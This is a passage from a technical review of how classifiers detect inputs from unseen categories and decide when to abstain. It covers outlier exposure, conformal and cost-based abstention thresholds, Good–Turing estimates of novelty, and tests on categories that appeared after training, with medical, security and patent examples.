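The entropic loss produced an improvement of 0.17 on new photographs of the training unknowns, but only 0.03 on categories the network had never seen. A developer who tested only on the training unknowns would have overestimated the benefit for unseen categories.

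Training on unknowns carried over better to unseen categories in an easier test, where the known categories were dog breeds, the training unknowns were other four-legged animals and the unseen categories included vehicles and food. There the entropic loss raised the AUROC for unseen categories from 0.88 to 0.97. Similarly, Dhamija and colleagues found that using letters as training unknowns helped a digit classifier reject photographs of objects, but using photographs did not help it reject letters. The most useful training unknowns therefore seem to be those that closely resemble the known categories. For a skin classifier, images of other skin conditions should help more than a much larger collection of images of cars and flowers.

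The source of the images matters too. *Predictive Sample Assignment* warns that detectors can learn differences between datasets instead of differences between categories. If the known training images all came from one hospital and the unknown ones from another, a network might learn to tell the two hospitals' scanners apart. It would then abstain on known diseases scanned at the second hospital and accept new diseases scanned at the first.

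Recent work has not removed these problems. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions between a known category and a similar new one. Developers of driving systems paste unfamiliar objects into street scenes, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) raises the same concern about overfitting to those objects. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) at least avoids the most obvious measurement error by drawing training and test outliers from separate groups of datasets.

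*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a demanding test with 100 ImageNet categories as known and 800 others as training unknowns. On other image collections, outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.86. A threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 69% of unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method reduced that share to 64%, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.81. Neither this test nor Shah's used categories that arose after training, so neither shows whether such training helps with a disease that emerged after developers chose their examples.

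### Withholding categories in rotation

Developers can check carry-over on their own data by withholding different categories in turn. Dhamija and colleagues suggest a simple form they call cross-class calibration, in which developers train with half of the background categories and choose the loss's settings by testing on the other half. A fuller version would divide the rare conditions into five groups, train five networks, each without one group, and test each network on the group left out of its training. Developers could also withhold common conditions, one or a few at a time, by removing them from both the taxonomy and the training data.

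Comparing each network with one trained only on known categories shows where the unknown examples help. In an invented case, ordinary training gives an AUROC of 0.75 on each of five groups, while training with unknown examples gives 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.55. The average rises to 0.81, but detection of the last group falls almost to chance, which a single split could easily have missed.

How developers group the categories they withhold affects the result. If they withhold one fungal infection and train on five others, the network may detect it by its resemblance to them. Withholding all six together better imitates a disease with no close relatives in the data. Dhamija and colleagues similarly divided CIFAR-100 by broad groups instead of single categories.

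Rotation requires five training runs, and it usually doesn't test the network that developers finally deploy, because that network trains on all the groups and leaves none withheld for testing. If developers also use the results to choose settings, they need further conditions that played no part in the rotation, like the 65 in Roy and colleagues' test group.

Detecting every withheld category gives only limited assurance. Suppose developers withhold 20 families of disease and the system detects all of them adequately. If future families were a random draw from the same population, the system could still fail on up to 14% of them, at 95% confidence. New diseases are not a random draw from that population, because doctors have already learned to recognise and label all the withheld ones. The chest X-ray system that Nabulsi and colleagues trained without known tuberculosis cases detected tuberculosis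 far better than COVID-19. COVID-19 often leaves no visible sign on an X-ray, so withholding tuberculosis could not have revealed this weakness to the developers.

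## Setting the abstention threshold

A novelty score ranks inputs, but the developer still has to choose the score at which the classifier abstains. The table lists four ways to choose it. Each method's guarantee holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

| Procedure | What the developer fixes | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of known cases | Share of known cases sent to review | A limit on false abstentions | Missed novelty |
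| Lowest cost | Prices of errors and reviews | The lowest average cost | Any particular error rate |
| Review capacity | Number of reviews | A queue that reviewers can handle | Errors among the answers |
| Certified limit | Highest acceptable selective risk | An error rate below the limit, with stated confidence | How many cases get an answer |

### Limiting abstentions on known cases

The usual procedure needs no examples of new categories. The developer scores a set of known cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and picks a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. With few cases, this gives a future case slightly more than a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The conformal p-value corrects the error. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use scores that are low for unusual inputs. With the direction reversed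 to match a novelty score, their formula is

p = (1 + number of calibration cases scoring at least as high as the input) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. The classifier abstains when p is at most α, the share of known cases that the developer is willing to send to review.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration scans, and 3 of them score at least as high as a new scan. Then p is 4/100, so with α at 5% the classifier abstains. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and future cases would not change their joint probabilities. If the new scan shows a known disease, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. That 5% includes cases the classifier would have got wrong, so the share of all known cases where it abstains but would have been right is at most 5%.

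This argument works for any score, however bad. With a score unrelated to novelty, the classifier would abstain on 5% of known cases and 5% of new ones. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, point out that thresholds based only on known cases don't control how many new cases are missed. On one standard benchmark of small photographs, detectors with such thresholds accepted between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar images.

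The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 scans, the true rate at the hospital's threshold has a 90% chance of falling between about 2% and 9%. With 999 scans, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues warn that a developer with an unlucky calibration set will keep exceeding the limit, and they construct stricter p-values that hold for at least a chosen share of developers, such as 95%. The stricter p-values sometimes detect fewer outliers.

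### Minimising stated costs

A developer who can assign a penalty to each outcome can test many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, using general-purpose OpenAI models and photographs of the inside of the bladder. They set the penalty at 2 for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for an abstention. Each model estimated the probability p that an image showed a malignant tumour. The system answered "malignant" when p reached an upper threshold, "benign" when p was at or below a lower one, and abstained in between. They searched for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total penalty on 287 images, moving each threshold one percentage point at a time.

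If the model's probabilities were accurate, both thresholds would follow from the comparison of expected losses behind Chow's rule. Answering "malignant" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p is below 0.15, which means p is above 85%. Answering "benign" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 2p is below 0.15, which means p is below 7.5%. For GPT-5 with the most detailed instructions, the search found thresholds of 85% and 5%.

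With those thresholds, GPT-5 answered 62% of 1,433 images taken under ordinary white light and got 98.1% of them right, compared with 86.7% when it answered every image. The reported rates imply the following approximate totals:

| Policy | Missed tumours | False alarms | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every image | 160 | 30 | 0 | 350 |
| Use the two thresholds | 6 | 11 | 544 | 105 |
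| Abstain on every image | 0 | 0 | 1,433 | 215 |

For GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model, no pair of thresholds was cheaper than abstaining on everything, so at these prices the hospital would do better not to use that model.

The accuracy figure is probably too high. The 1,433 images appear to include the 287 used to set the thresholds, and the dataset came from only 23 patients, so the remaining images may closely resemble the tuning ones. Prat and colleagues included the 0.15 penalty for abstaining to stop the search from choosing to abstain on everything, not to measure a urologist's time. The conclusion doesn't depend much on its exact value, though, since these two thresholds would still beat answering every image at any penalty below about 0.6.

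The penalties cover only confusion between benign and malignant. To add a penalty for missing a case that fits no known category, a developer would also need an estimate of how common such cases are, and they cannot get one from tuning images that all belong to known categories.

### Matching the queue to the reviewers

If a clinic can review 300 of every 10,000 cases, it can sort the cases by score and review the top 300. This keeps the workload fixed but doesn't guarantee anything about the other 9,700.

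In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) estimate how many errors would remain after a fixed number of reviews. Their model predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, and it was wrong about 222 of 1,000. They assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the errors sent to them. Reviewing 235 patients at random would then leave about 180 errors, while reviewing the 235 least confident predictions would leave 156. Even when reviewers got the least confident predictions, 18% of the unreviewed ones were wrong.

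When cases from new categories are rare, most of the cases in the abstention queue belong to known categories. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are new, and a detector abstains on 80% of the new cases and 5% of the known ones. The queue will then hold 80 new cases and 495 known ones.

| | New | Known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Answered | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 14% of the cases in the queue are new. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces slightly different images, and the classifier, with the same threshold, now abstains on 20% of known cases. The queue grows to 2,060 cases, of which 1,980 are known and 80, or fewer than 4%, are new. At ten minutes a case, review time rises from 96 hours to 343. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in a system, and a reviewer here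 would see about 25 known cases for every new one. Raising the threshold until the queue shrinks back to 575 would let more of the new cases through without review.

A developer can instead set a limit, α, on the average share of known cases in the queue, called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m cases from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most αk/m, and sends the first k cases to review. Conformal p-values from one calibration set all depend on the same cases, which invalidates some statistical tests, but Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α.

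Limiting the share of known cases among those sent to review requires a strict threshold when new cases are rare. To send 100 of 10,000 cases to review with no more than a fifth of them known, on average, each of the 100 must have a p-value of at most 0.2 × 100/10,000, or 0.2%. A p-value that low requires at least 499 calibration cases. A detector that catches 80% of new cases at a 5% threshold may catch far fewer at 0.2%.

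### Certifying the error rate

Some hospitals will want evidence that the classifier's selective risk, its error rate on the cases it answers, is below, say, 1%. If the true selective risk were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in m answered cases would be 0.99 to the power of m, which falls below 5% when m reaches 299. A developer who checks 299 answered cases and finds no errors can claim a selective risk below 1% with 95% confidence. If the developer finds one error, the same claim requires 473 cases. For any number of errors, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives the highest error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing that few.

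A developer who tests many thresholds and keeps the best one is more likely to choose one that did well by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Correcting for that many tests raises the required number of error-free cases from 299 to 871.

Gogulapati's classifier sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93% accuracy. Using the entropy of its probabilities as the score, he could certify an error rate below 5% at 71% coverage with 250 calibration images, 81% with 500 and 85% with 1,000. In the last case only 2% of the answers were wrong, so the bound's caution had reduced coverage somewhat. A simple distance score was much harder to certify because more of its most trusted answers were wrong, and he could not certify it at all with 250 or 500 images.

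Yu and colleagues applied the same method to their intensive-care models. They tested 26 confidence thresholds on 500 patients, checked the chosen one on another 500, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The results for predicting a long stay were poor:

| Limit on selective risk | Average coverage | Splits with no usable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 0.7% | 94.6% |
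| 20% | 15.0% | 49.9% |

The certificates were reliable, since selective risk exceeded the limit in fewer than 1% of splits. A fixed rule without a guarantee answered 77% of cases with an error rate of 18.4%, but 500 patients were too few to confirm that its true error rate was below 20%.

Models that predicted whether patients would die did much better. They were certified at a 10% error limit while answering 86–97% of cases. But only about one patient in ten died. In the data from around 200 hospitals, 9.2% did, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong less than 10% of the time and miss every death. A hospital would need a separate limit on missed deaths.

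Selective risk hides errors on new categories in the same way. In the example with 10,000 cases, missing all 100 new ones would raise selective risk by only about one percentage point. The certificate also doesn't strictly apply to patients with a disease that appears after calibration, because the calibration patients cannot include anyone who has it.

Limiting missed novelty directly requires looking for it among the cases the system answers. In *ASAT*, people label every case on which the system abstains and a random sample of those it answers. The system uses these labels to estimate missed novelty and adjust the threshold. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) introduced this sampling, and *ASAT* also uses the labels to improve the score.

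Sampling requires many reviews when new cases are rare. Checking 5% of the 9,425 answers takes 471 reviews and finds, on average, one of the 20 missed cases. The system counts that one as 20, which gives the right estimate of 20% missed novelty. But the sample has a 36% chance of containing none, which would give an estimate of zero. Yamada and colleagues therefore add a safety margin. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, their formula requires roughly 27,000 new cases to certify that missed novelty is below 5%. The guarantee also holds only if new cases keep coming from the same mix. When the mix changed in their experiments, missed novelty exceeded the limit only temporarily, but in a hospital that period would include the first patients with a new disease.

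### Keeping calibration data separate

A threshold can fail even when nothing in the world has changed. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, worked with a program that detects coughs in sound recordings and often mistakes speech for coughing. They computed the centre of the features of correctly detected coughs, then discarded any detection whose Mahalanobis distance from that centre exceeded a threshold. They split one collection of recordings into two halves and chose the threshold, 39.5, that gave the best F1 on the first half. F1 combines precision, the share of reported coughs that are real, with recall, the share of real coughs that the system reports:

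F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Tuning half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Recall | 71.1% | 21.3% |
| F1 | 82.0% | 34.3% |
| Average distance of detected coughs | 30.8 | 44.7 |

Solkhan and colleagues used the same coughs to compute the centre and to tune the distance threshold. Those coughs lay unusually close to the centre because it was fitted to them, so the threshold was too low for other coughs, and the system rejected most of the real coughs in the test half. They identify this cause, but also conclude that such thresholds do not transfer between datasets, or even between two halves of one dataset. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a threshold tuned on coughs not used to compute the centre might have worked on both halves.

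The distance itself still separated false detections from real ones on the test half, with an AUROC of 0.86. A threshold that kept 90% of the correctly detected coughs removed 65% of the false detections, but Solkhan and colleagues had to choose that threshold using the test labels. A third set of recordings would have solved this problem. Gogulapati, for example, computed the category centres from 1,000 images and chose the thresholds with another 1,000. Conformal p-values require the same separation, because a case used to fit the score is no longer exchangeable with a future one.

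### Separate thresholds for categories or consequences

The ImageNet comparison of novelty scores showed that a single threshold can treat known categories unequally, and a 5% limit on abstentions does not prevent this. Suppose a clinic's calibration set contains 900 moles and 100 dermatofibromas, and the classifier abstains on 18 of the moles and 32 of the dermatofibromas. The overall abstention rate is 5%, which meets the limit, but 2% of the moles and 32% of the dermatofibromas go to review.

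The clinic can limit unnecessary abstentions in each category by computing a p-value against that category's own calibration cases and abstaining only when every category's p-value is at most 5%. A real dermatofibroma then has at most a 5% chance of going to review, because its p-value against other dermatofibromas is that low at most 5% of the time. However, this rule makes the classifier more likely to miss a new disease, since the disease has to resemble only one known category to get an answer.

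Setting a separate limit for each category also requires more data. With n calibration cases in a category, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 cases. For a malware family with only 12 calibration cases, the strictest possible limit is 1/13, or about 8%.

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, studied this problem in factory inspection, where a detector may have only one to eight pictures of a normal product. With four pictures, the strictest possible limit on false alarms is 20%. When they artificially degraded the test images, the false-alarm rate reached 34.1% on one collection of products but stayed below the limit on another.

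A developer might try to reuse a threshold set on other categories. The calculation that gave 299 cases applies here too, but with categories in place of cases. Certifying an average false-alarm rate below 20% for an untested category takes at least 14 tested categories, even if none of them produces a false alarm. A 10% limit takes at least 29, and a 5% limit at least 59. More pictures of the same products don't reduce these numbers. Thai and Nguyen had three or four categories left for this final check, and none of their 960 configurations produced a usable threshold. Roy and colleagues' skin classifier had 26 common conditions, so at best it could qualify for the 20% limit.

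Grouping categories by consequence requires fewer thresholds. A skin classifier could have one threshold for answers that send the patient home and another for answers that lead to a biopsy. The bladder study similarly required 95% confidence for GPT-5 to label an image benign but only 85% to label it malignant, because the study weighted a missed tumour twice as heavily as a false alarm. Each group has more calibration cases than a single category would, though a rare disease can still have a high abstention rate within its group.

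### Tightening the threshold after a change

If a hospital knows how its mix of cases has changed, it can adjust the p-values. *ConfHit* (2026) weights each calibration case by how much more common such inputs have become. If scans of elderly patients are now twice as common, each one in the calibration set counts double. This doesn't work for a new disease, because the calibration set has no cases of it to weight.

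Often the hospital knows only that something has changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that becomes more cautious when it detects a change. The system uses a language model to choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on two unrelated tasks that stood in for future changes. The system tracks how far inputs lie from ordinary ones and how often the model picks each option. If either measure triggers an alarm, every later input must pass the stricter threshold.

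The test used simulated streams, each with 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 from a changed source, and set a 10% limit on selective risk. The table gives the share of streams that exceeded the limit after the change, for the smaller of two models.

| Change | No switch | Switch after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions on many subjects | 98% | 44% |
| Options reworded | 60% | 36% |
| Half the requests fit none of the listed topics | 20% | 38% |

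In the third test, which most closely resembles the arrival of new categories, switching reduced coverage from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer. The system answered only about nine inputs per stream, so a single error was enough to put a stream's error rate above 10%. This may explain some of the increase in streams above that level, but average selective risk also rose, from 7.2% to 8.6%. The system without the switch also used a different score, so the switch may not explain all of the differences in the table.

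A stricter threshold does little when the model is confident and wrong. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong, and the system abstained on only about 40% of those inputs. The input text had not changed, so the distance measure still scored them as familiar.

In a further comparison, applying the stricter threshold to every input from the start worked best. Selective risk exceeded 10% in 3 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 2 of 27 for the larger one, compared with 4 and 6 when only unfamiliar-looking inputs had to pass the stricter threshold. Applying it to every input reduced the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and they say it needs confirmation.

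Detectors also take time to raise an alarm. The best needed 2 to 13 inputs when every input came from the changed source, and the mildest change tested affected a quarter of inputs. A new disease that accounts for 1% of scans would take much longer to detect, and until then the old threshold would apply to its patients' scans. If a new scanner set off the alarm instead, a stricter threshold would lengthen a queue that has already grown from 575 cases to 2,060.

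Saeed and colleagues state that no method can guarantee a limit on selective risk under unseen changes. A hospital can certify a new threshold once experts have labelled cases from after the change, but a small sample may not be enough. After retraining their smaller model on new kinds of request, Saeed and colleagues used 160 labelled examples to set a new threshold for each kind. The model's selective risk on ordinary inputs was then 11.6%, above the 10% limit.

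## Estimating how often new categories will appear

The best threshold for abstaining depends on how often new categories will appear. Developers cannot estimate this from tuning data that contains only known categories. They can partly estimate it from a complete record of past cases, because the number of very rare categories in the record indicates how many categories are missing from it.

### Categories seen exactly once

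I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, and statisticians also credit Alan Turing with it. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next case belongs to a category with no earlier cases is

M₁ / n

where M₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once in the record and n is the number of cases. If a clinic has labelled 1,000 cases and 50 conditions appear once, the estimate is 5%.

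*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the estimate by leaving out one case at a time. The left-out case's condition is missing from the other 999 only if that case was the sole example, which is true of 50 of the 1,000 cases. So 5% of the cases would have had a condition new to the rest of the record, and the next case should have a new condition about as often.

Algebra gives the same result. On average, a category that makes up a share p of all cases adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the true probability that the next case belongs to a new category, because the category must be absent from all n recorded cases and then appear in the next one. It adds an average of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate. The two amounts are almost equal when p is small, and both are close to zero when the category is common.

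The estimate can be large in genetic diagnosis. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2022) sequenced the genes of patients with delayed development from 1,056 unrelated Korean families and found the cause in 433 families (*Diagnostic performance of automated, streamlined, daily updated exome analysis*). They identified 279 disease genes, 202 of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 202/433, or 47%, so nearly half of the next families diagnosed would have a disease gene not found in the first 433.

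Most of those genes would be new to the clinic's record but already listed in medical databases. A classifier trained only on the 433 families would have no examples of them, so the estimate helps predict how often the classifier would fail. The estimate does not predict how often doctors will see a disease that nobody has described. The calculation leaves out the other 623 families, who had no diagnosis, although some of them may have had such a disease.

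Developers can also make the estimate too low by removing rare categories before calculating it. Roy and colleagues left rare skin conditions out of their taxonomy. No category in it appears only once, so the estimate would be zero, even though the rare conditions made up about a fifth of the cases. The calculation needs the full record, including conditions with too few cases for training.

A small estimate can have a large proportional error. If the true probability is 0.1%, a record of 1,000 cases will contain about one category seen once, but it could easily contain none or three. Three would make the estimate too high by only 0.2 percentage points, but would triple the weight on novelty in the abstention rule. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof by Ohannessian and Dahleh that this proportional error need not disappear even with unlimited data. It does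 disappear when the frequencies of rare categories follow a suitable power law, with a long tail of ever rarer ones.

### Prediction sets that omit unseen categories

Conformal prediction can return several candidate categories with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them. Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the right category 90% of the time and has 99 labelled calibration cases. For each case, the developer computes one minus the softmax share of the correct category, then takes the 90th smallest result. If that result is 0.85, the set for a new input includes every category with a share of at least 15%. A scar with shares of 67%, 24% and 9% would get the set "basal cell carcinoma or benign keratosis".

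A prediction set's hit rate is the probability that it contains the right category. Conformal papers call this coverage, which is different from the share of inputs a classifier answers. The guarantee on the hit rate relies on exchangeability, as do the p-values that limit false abstentions. It also requires the right category to be one of the candidates. Exchangeability does not ensure this, because the next patient may have a rare condition that has not appeared before.

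In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove limits on the hit rate, the probability that the prediction set contains the true category. If the developer allows an error rate of α and the next case has probability μ of belonging to an unseen category, the hit rate is at least 1 − α − μ. It cannot exceed 1 − μ, because the set is wrong whenever the category is unseen. With a 90% target and μ at 5%, the hit rate could be as low as 85%.

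One example uses a Dirichlet process, a standard model with no limit on the number of categories. After n cases, the next one starts a new category with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ controls how often new categories appear. Otherwise it joins an existing category, and is more likely to join a larger one. When θ and n are both 100, the next case has a 50% chance of belonging to a new category, so prediction sets that list only existing categories can include the right one at most 50% of the time, even if designed for 90%.

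### Adding a symbol for "some unseen category"

To repair the guarantee, Xie and colleagues let a set include a symbol that stands for every category absent from the record. They call it the joker. Adding it to every set would make the sets almost useless, so they first test whether they can rule out a new category. The simplest version of the test uses the p-value

p = (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

Suppose M₁ of the n labelled cases are the only examples of their categories. If the next case belongs to a new category, then M₁ + 1 of the n + 1 cases are the only examples of theirs. Because the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have arrived last, so the probability p that the last case is the only example of its category is (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 labelled cases and 49 categories seen once, p is 50/1000, or 0.05.

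This p-value is the same for every input. If the developer allows the test a 5% error rate, the test rules out a new category every time, and the system misses all the new cases. At 4%, the test never rules one out, and every prediction set includes the joker.

Xie and colleagues therefore use the input's features as well. They train a model on cases from categories seen at least twice, then use it to score how familiar an input looks. The 49 single examples serve as a comparison group:

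p = (1 + number of single examples that look at least as familiar as the input) / (n + 1)

If nine of the 49 look at least as familiar, p is 10/1000, or 0.01. If all 49 do, p is 0.05 again. A developer who allows a total error rate of 10% could divide it as follows:

1. Allow 2% for the test, and rule out a new category when p is at most 0.02.
2. Allow 8% for the ordinary conformal set, which means building it with a 92% target.
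3. Add the joker to that set unless the test ruled out a new category.

A set now fails if the case is new and the joker is absent, which happens at most 2% of the time, or if the case belongs to a recorded category that the ordinary set omits, which happens at most 8% of the time. The hit rate is therefore at least 90%. The full method can also give part of the error allowance to a test of whether the case's category is already in the record. When that test rules out every recorded category, the set contains only the joker. In the simulated experiments, the automatic division of the allowance gave none of it to this test.

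### What the joker costs in practice

Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, treating each person as a category and setting a target hit rate of 80%. They drew the images from 2,000 people and varied how many were in the labelled record.

| | 2,000 labelled images | 6,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Test images of people absent from the record | 33% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
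| Average number of names per set | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Sets that include the joker | 77% | 18% |
| New people whose set includes the joker | 92% | 55% |

With the smaller record, ordinary sets could have reached at most 67%. The repaired sets met their target, but the figures imply that they also included the joker for about 70% of people already in the record. A system that abstained whenever the joker appeared would therefore send most known people to review. With the larger record, the repaired sets included the joker for only about 16% of known people, but they left it out for 45% of new people.

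The method has a clearer advantage over conformal prediction with a classifier that has its own "unknown" category. That approach must set aside part of the record for calibration, and its "unknown" label then covers everyone who appears only in that part. When Xie and colleagues replaced the label with all the names it covered, the two strongest versions produced sets averaging more than 30 names with the smaller record and between six and seven with the larger one. With the larger record, however, one of these versions detected more new people than the method did, 83% against 55%.

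In a simulation where a third of cases were new, the goal was for prediction sets to include the correct answer 90% of the time. For categories that appeared once or never in the record, ordinary sets included it 33–40% of the time, compared with 88–92% for the repaired sets. The repaired sets were also more useful, partly because any category's only example always went into the training data instead of the calibration data. This kept the sets below two names on average in most settings, while a random split gave 28 or more.

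The guarantee is weakest for the new categories that are hardest to anticipate. When only about 0.6% of the simulated cases were new, no prediction set included the joker, the label for a new category, so the system missed every new case. It still met the 90% target, which allowed errors in far more than 0.6% of cases.

The version in these experiments also adjusts the error allowance using the Good–Turing estimate and uses the data to choose how to divide that allowance. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this version performs best but has no guarantee for a record of limited size.

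### When past and future cases cannot be shuffled

All these calculations assume that the next case could have arrived earlier. That is reasonable for a rare inherited disease, because the disease was present all along, and a patient with it could have been the tenth to visit a clinic or the thousandth.

Using the number of conditions seen only once to estimate how often new ones will appear assumes that the cases could have come in any order. That assumption is not reasonable for an infection that emerged last month. *Global discovery of human-infective RNA viruses* notes that rabies and measles have circulated in people for thousands of years, while HIV-1 and the SARS coronavirus emerged much more recently. COVID-19 patients, for example, could not have appeared in a hospital's records for 2015. The hospital's records from before December 2019 might contain many conditions seen only once,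 or none, but neither result would be evidence about when COVID-19 would arrive. Xie and colleagues leave this kind of change over time to future work.

Even old categories can violate the assumption if their cases arrive in bursts. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common malware families, and each attack has a 90% chance of repeating the previous attack's family and is otherwise a fresh random draw. A log of 1,000 attacks will contain about 100 families, so a fresh draw would have a 99% chance of being from an unseen family. But the Good–Turing estimate will be only about 1%, because most families arrive in runs and only about ten will appear exactly once. Pananjady and colleagues prove that this kind of failure persists however long the record grows, provided the number of categories is larger still.

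Their remedy is to leave out a window of neighbouring cases along with the hidden one. An attack then counts as new if its family appears nowhere outside the window, even if the next ten attacks belong to the same family. The window must be much longer than a typical run of related cases. A simpler precaution is to count each outbreak or campaign once, much as Seo and colleagues counted families instead of individual patients. Neither approach helps with a virus that did not exist when the record ended.

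Developers can use their own data to check the assumption that the mix of cases is stable. If the first 1,000 cases give an estimate of 5%, about ten of the next 200 should belong to categories absent from the first 1,000. Finding 30 would be strong evidence that the mix had changed. After such a change, conformal sets can also contain the correct category much less often. Finding about ten would suggest that the mix had been stable so far, but it could still change next month.

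### Counting cases that arrived before their category

Old records offer another estimate, which does not require shuffling. Developers can count how many past cases experts later assigned to a category that did not exist when the case arrived:

1. Record when each case arrived and when each category in the current taxonomy came into use.
2. Ask experts to relabel the old cases, or a random sample of them, with the current taxonomy.
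3. For each month or year, compute the share of cases whose current category is newer than the case.
4. Give every period the same follow-up, for example by counting only categories created within five years of the case.

Comparing reclassification rates across years requires following each year's items for the same length of time. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, compared each US patent's main class when it was granted with its class in 2015. About 40% of patents from 1976 had changed class, compared with roughly 10% of those from the 1990s and almost none of the most recent. The recent patents had changed less because the patent office had less time to create new classes for them, not because patents had become easier to classify.

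These percentages also include moves that have nothing to do with novelty. Beekeeping patents moved from class 6 to class 449 in 1988, and the class kept its name. Lafond and Kim looked more closely at three new classes and counted the patents that were older than the class itself:

| Class | Created | Earlier patents now in it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 1997 | 6,240 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1998 | 1,270 |
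| Combinatorial chemistry | 2007 | 1,090 |

The oldest patent in the fabric class dates from 1845, and nearly all of those granted since 1976 came from a single broader class. A classifier that used the broader class would have been imprecise but not badly wrong. The oldest artificial intelligence patent, for an "adaptive neuron" in 1963, had been classified under electrical communications, which would have been much less helpful to someone searching for neural networks. Developers should count splits of an old category separately from cases where the old category was wrong, because the resulting errors differ in severity.

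Medical researchers have made similar counts by reanalysing stored genetic data. Seo and colleagues checked undiagnosed patients against updated databases every day and diagnosed 26 of them (about 2.5% of the 1,056 families) with diseases first described after 2019. *Reanalysis of exome negative patients with rare disease* followed up 150 Dutch children five years after their first test, and 13 of them (about 9%) received a diagnosis because of a newly discovered link between a gene and a disease. The longer wait probably explains part of the difference, although the patients also differed. Both figures are minimums, because many patients still had no diagnosis.

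Rates from one field may not apply to another. *Recommendations for the re-analysis of existing genomic data from patients with epilepsy* reports that a list of genes for diagnosing epilepsy gained 244 entries in two and a half years, significantly more than most other lists examined.

### Why an average can mislead

Counting new categories is easier than counting the cases in them, but much less useful for setting a threshold. In *Temporal trends in the discovery of human viruses*, Woolhouse, Howey and colleagues (2008) found an average of more than two new species of human virus reported each year and forecast another 10 to 40 by 2020. Their count includes each species once, whether it infects a dozen people or causes a pandemic.

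The rate of discovery also changes over time. *Human viruses* finds several points where the rate rose significantly, and the possible influences it lists include better laboratory methods, greater effort, changes in the rules for naming species, and the emergence of new viruses. Administrative decisions can also slow the rate. The US patent office added about 2.4 classes a year over the long run but almost none while granting its latest two million patents, perhaps because it was preparing to adopt a different system.

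Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients in each of ten quarters. In nine of them, two patients have a disease that doctors name only later, and in the other, an outbreak raises that number to 182. The average rate is 2%, ten times the rate in a quiet quarter and about a ninth of the rate during the outbreak. With the costs used earlier, a classifier with 99% confidence should abstain once the chance of a new disease passes 0.8%. If the hospital used the average for every patient, it would review every answer given with 99% confidence in the nine quiet quarters, although only 0.2% of patients had a new disease. If it planned staffing around the average, it would expect 20 patients with a new disease in the outbreak quarter and get 182.

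## Testing on categories that appeared after training

The most direct way to check whether a classifier abstains on new categories is to train it on older cases and test it on later ones. Most of the evidence comes from security, where new kinds of attack appear constantly and public services record when each malicious file was first seen. Few studies split their data by time, include categories absent from the training data and use a classifier that can abstain, so most provide only partial evidence.

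### Running the test

An organisation with dated records can run the test in five steps:

1. Choose a past date, and freeze the taxonomy, the training cases and their labels as they stood on that date.
2. Train the classifier and set its abstention threshold using only those cases. Write the threshold down before looking at anything later.
3. Ask experts to label the later cases with the current taxonomy and mark each one as known, changed or new. A changed case belongs to a category on the old list but differs from its earlier examples, like a malware family that its authors have rewritten.
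4. Run the classifier once on the later cases.
5. Report missed novelty for each new category, false abstentions for known and changed cases separately, selective risk, and the number of cases sent to review each month.

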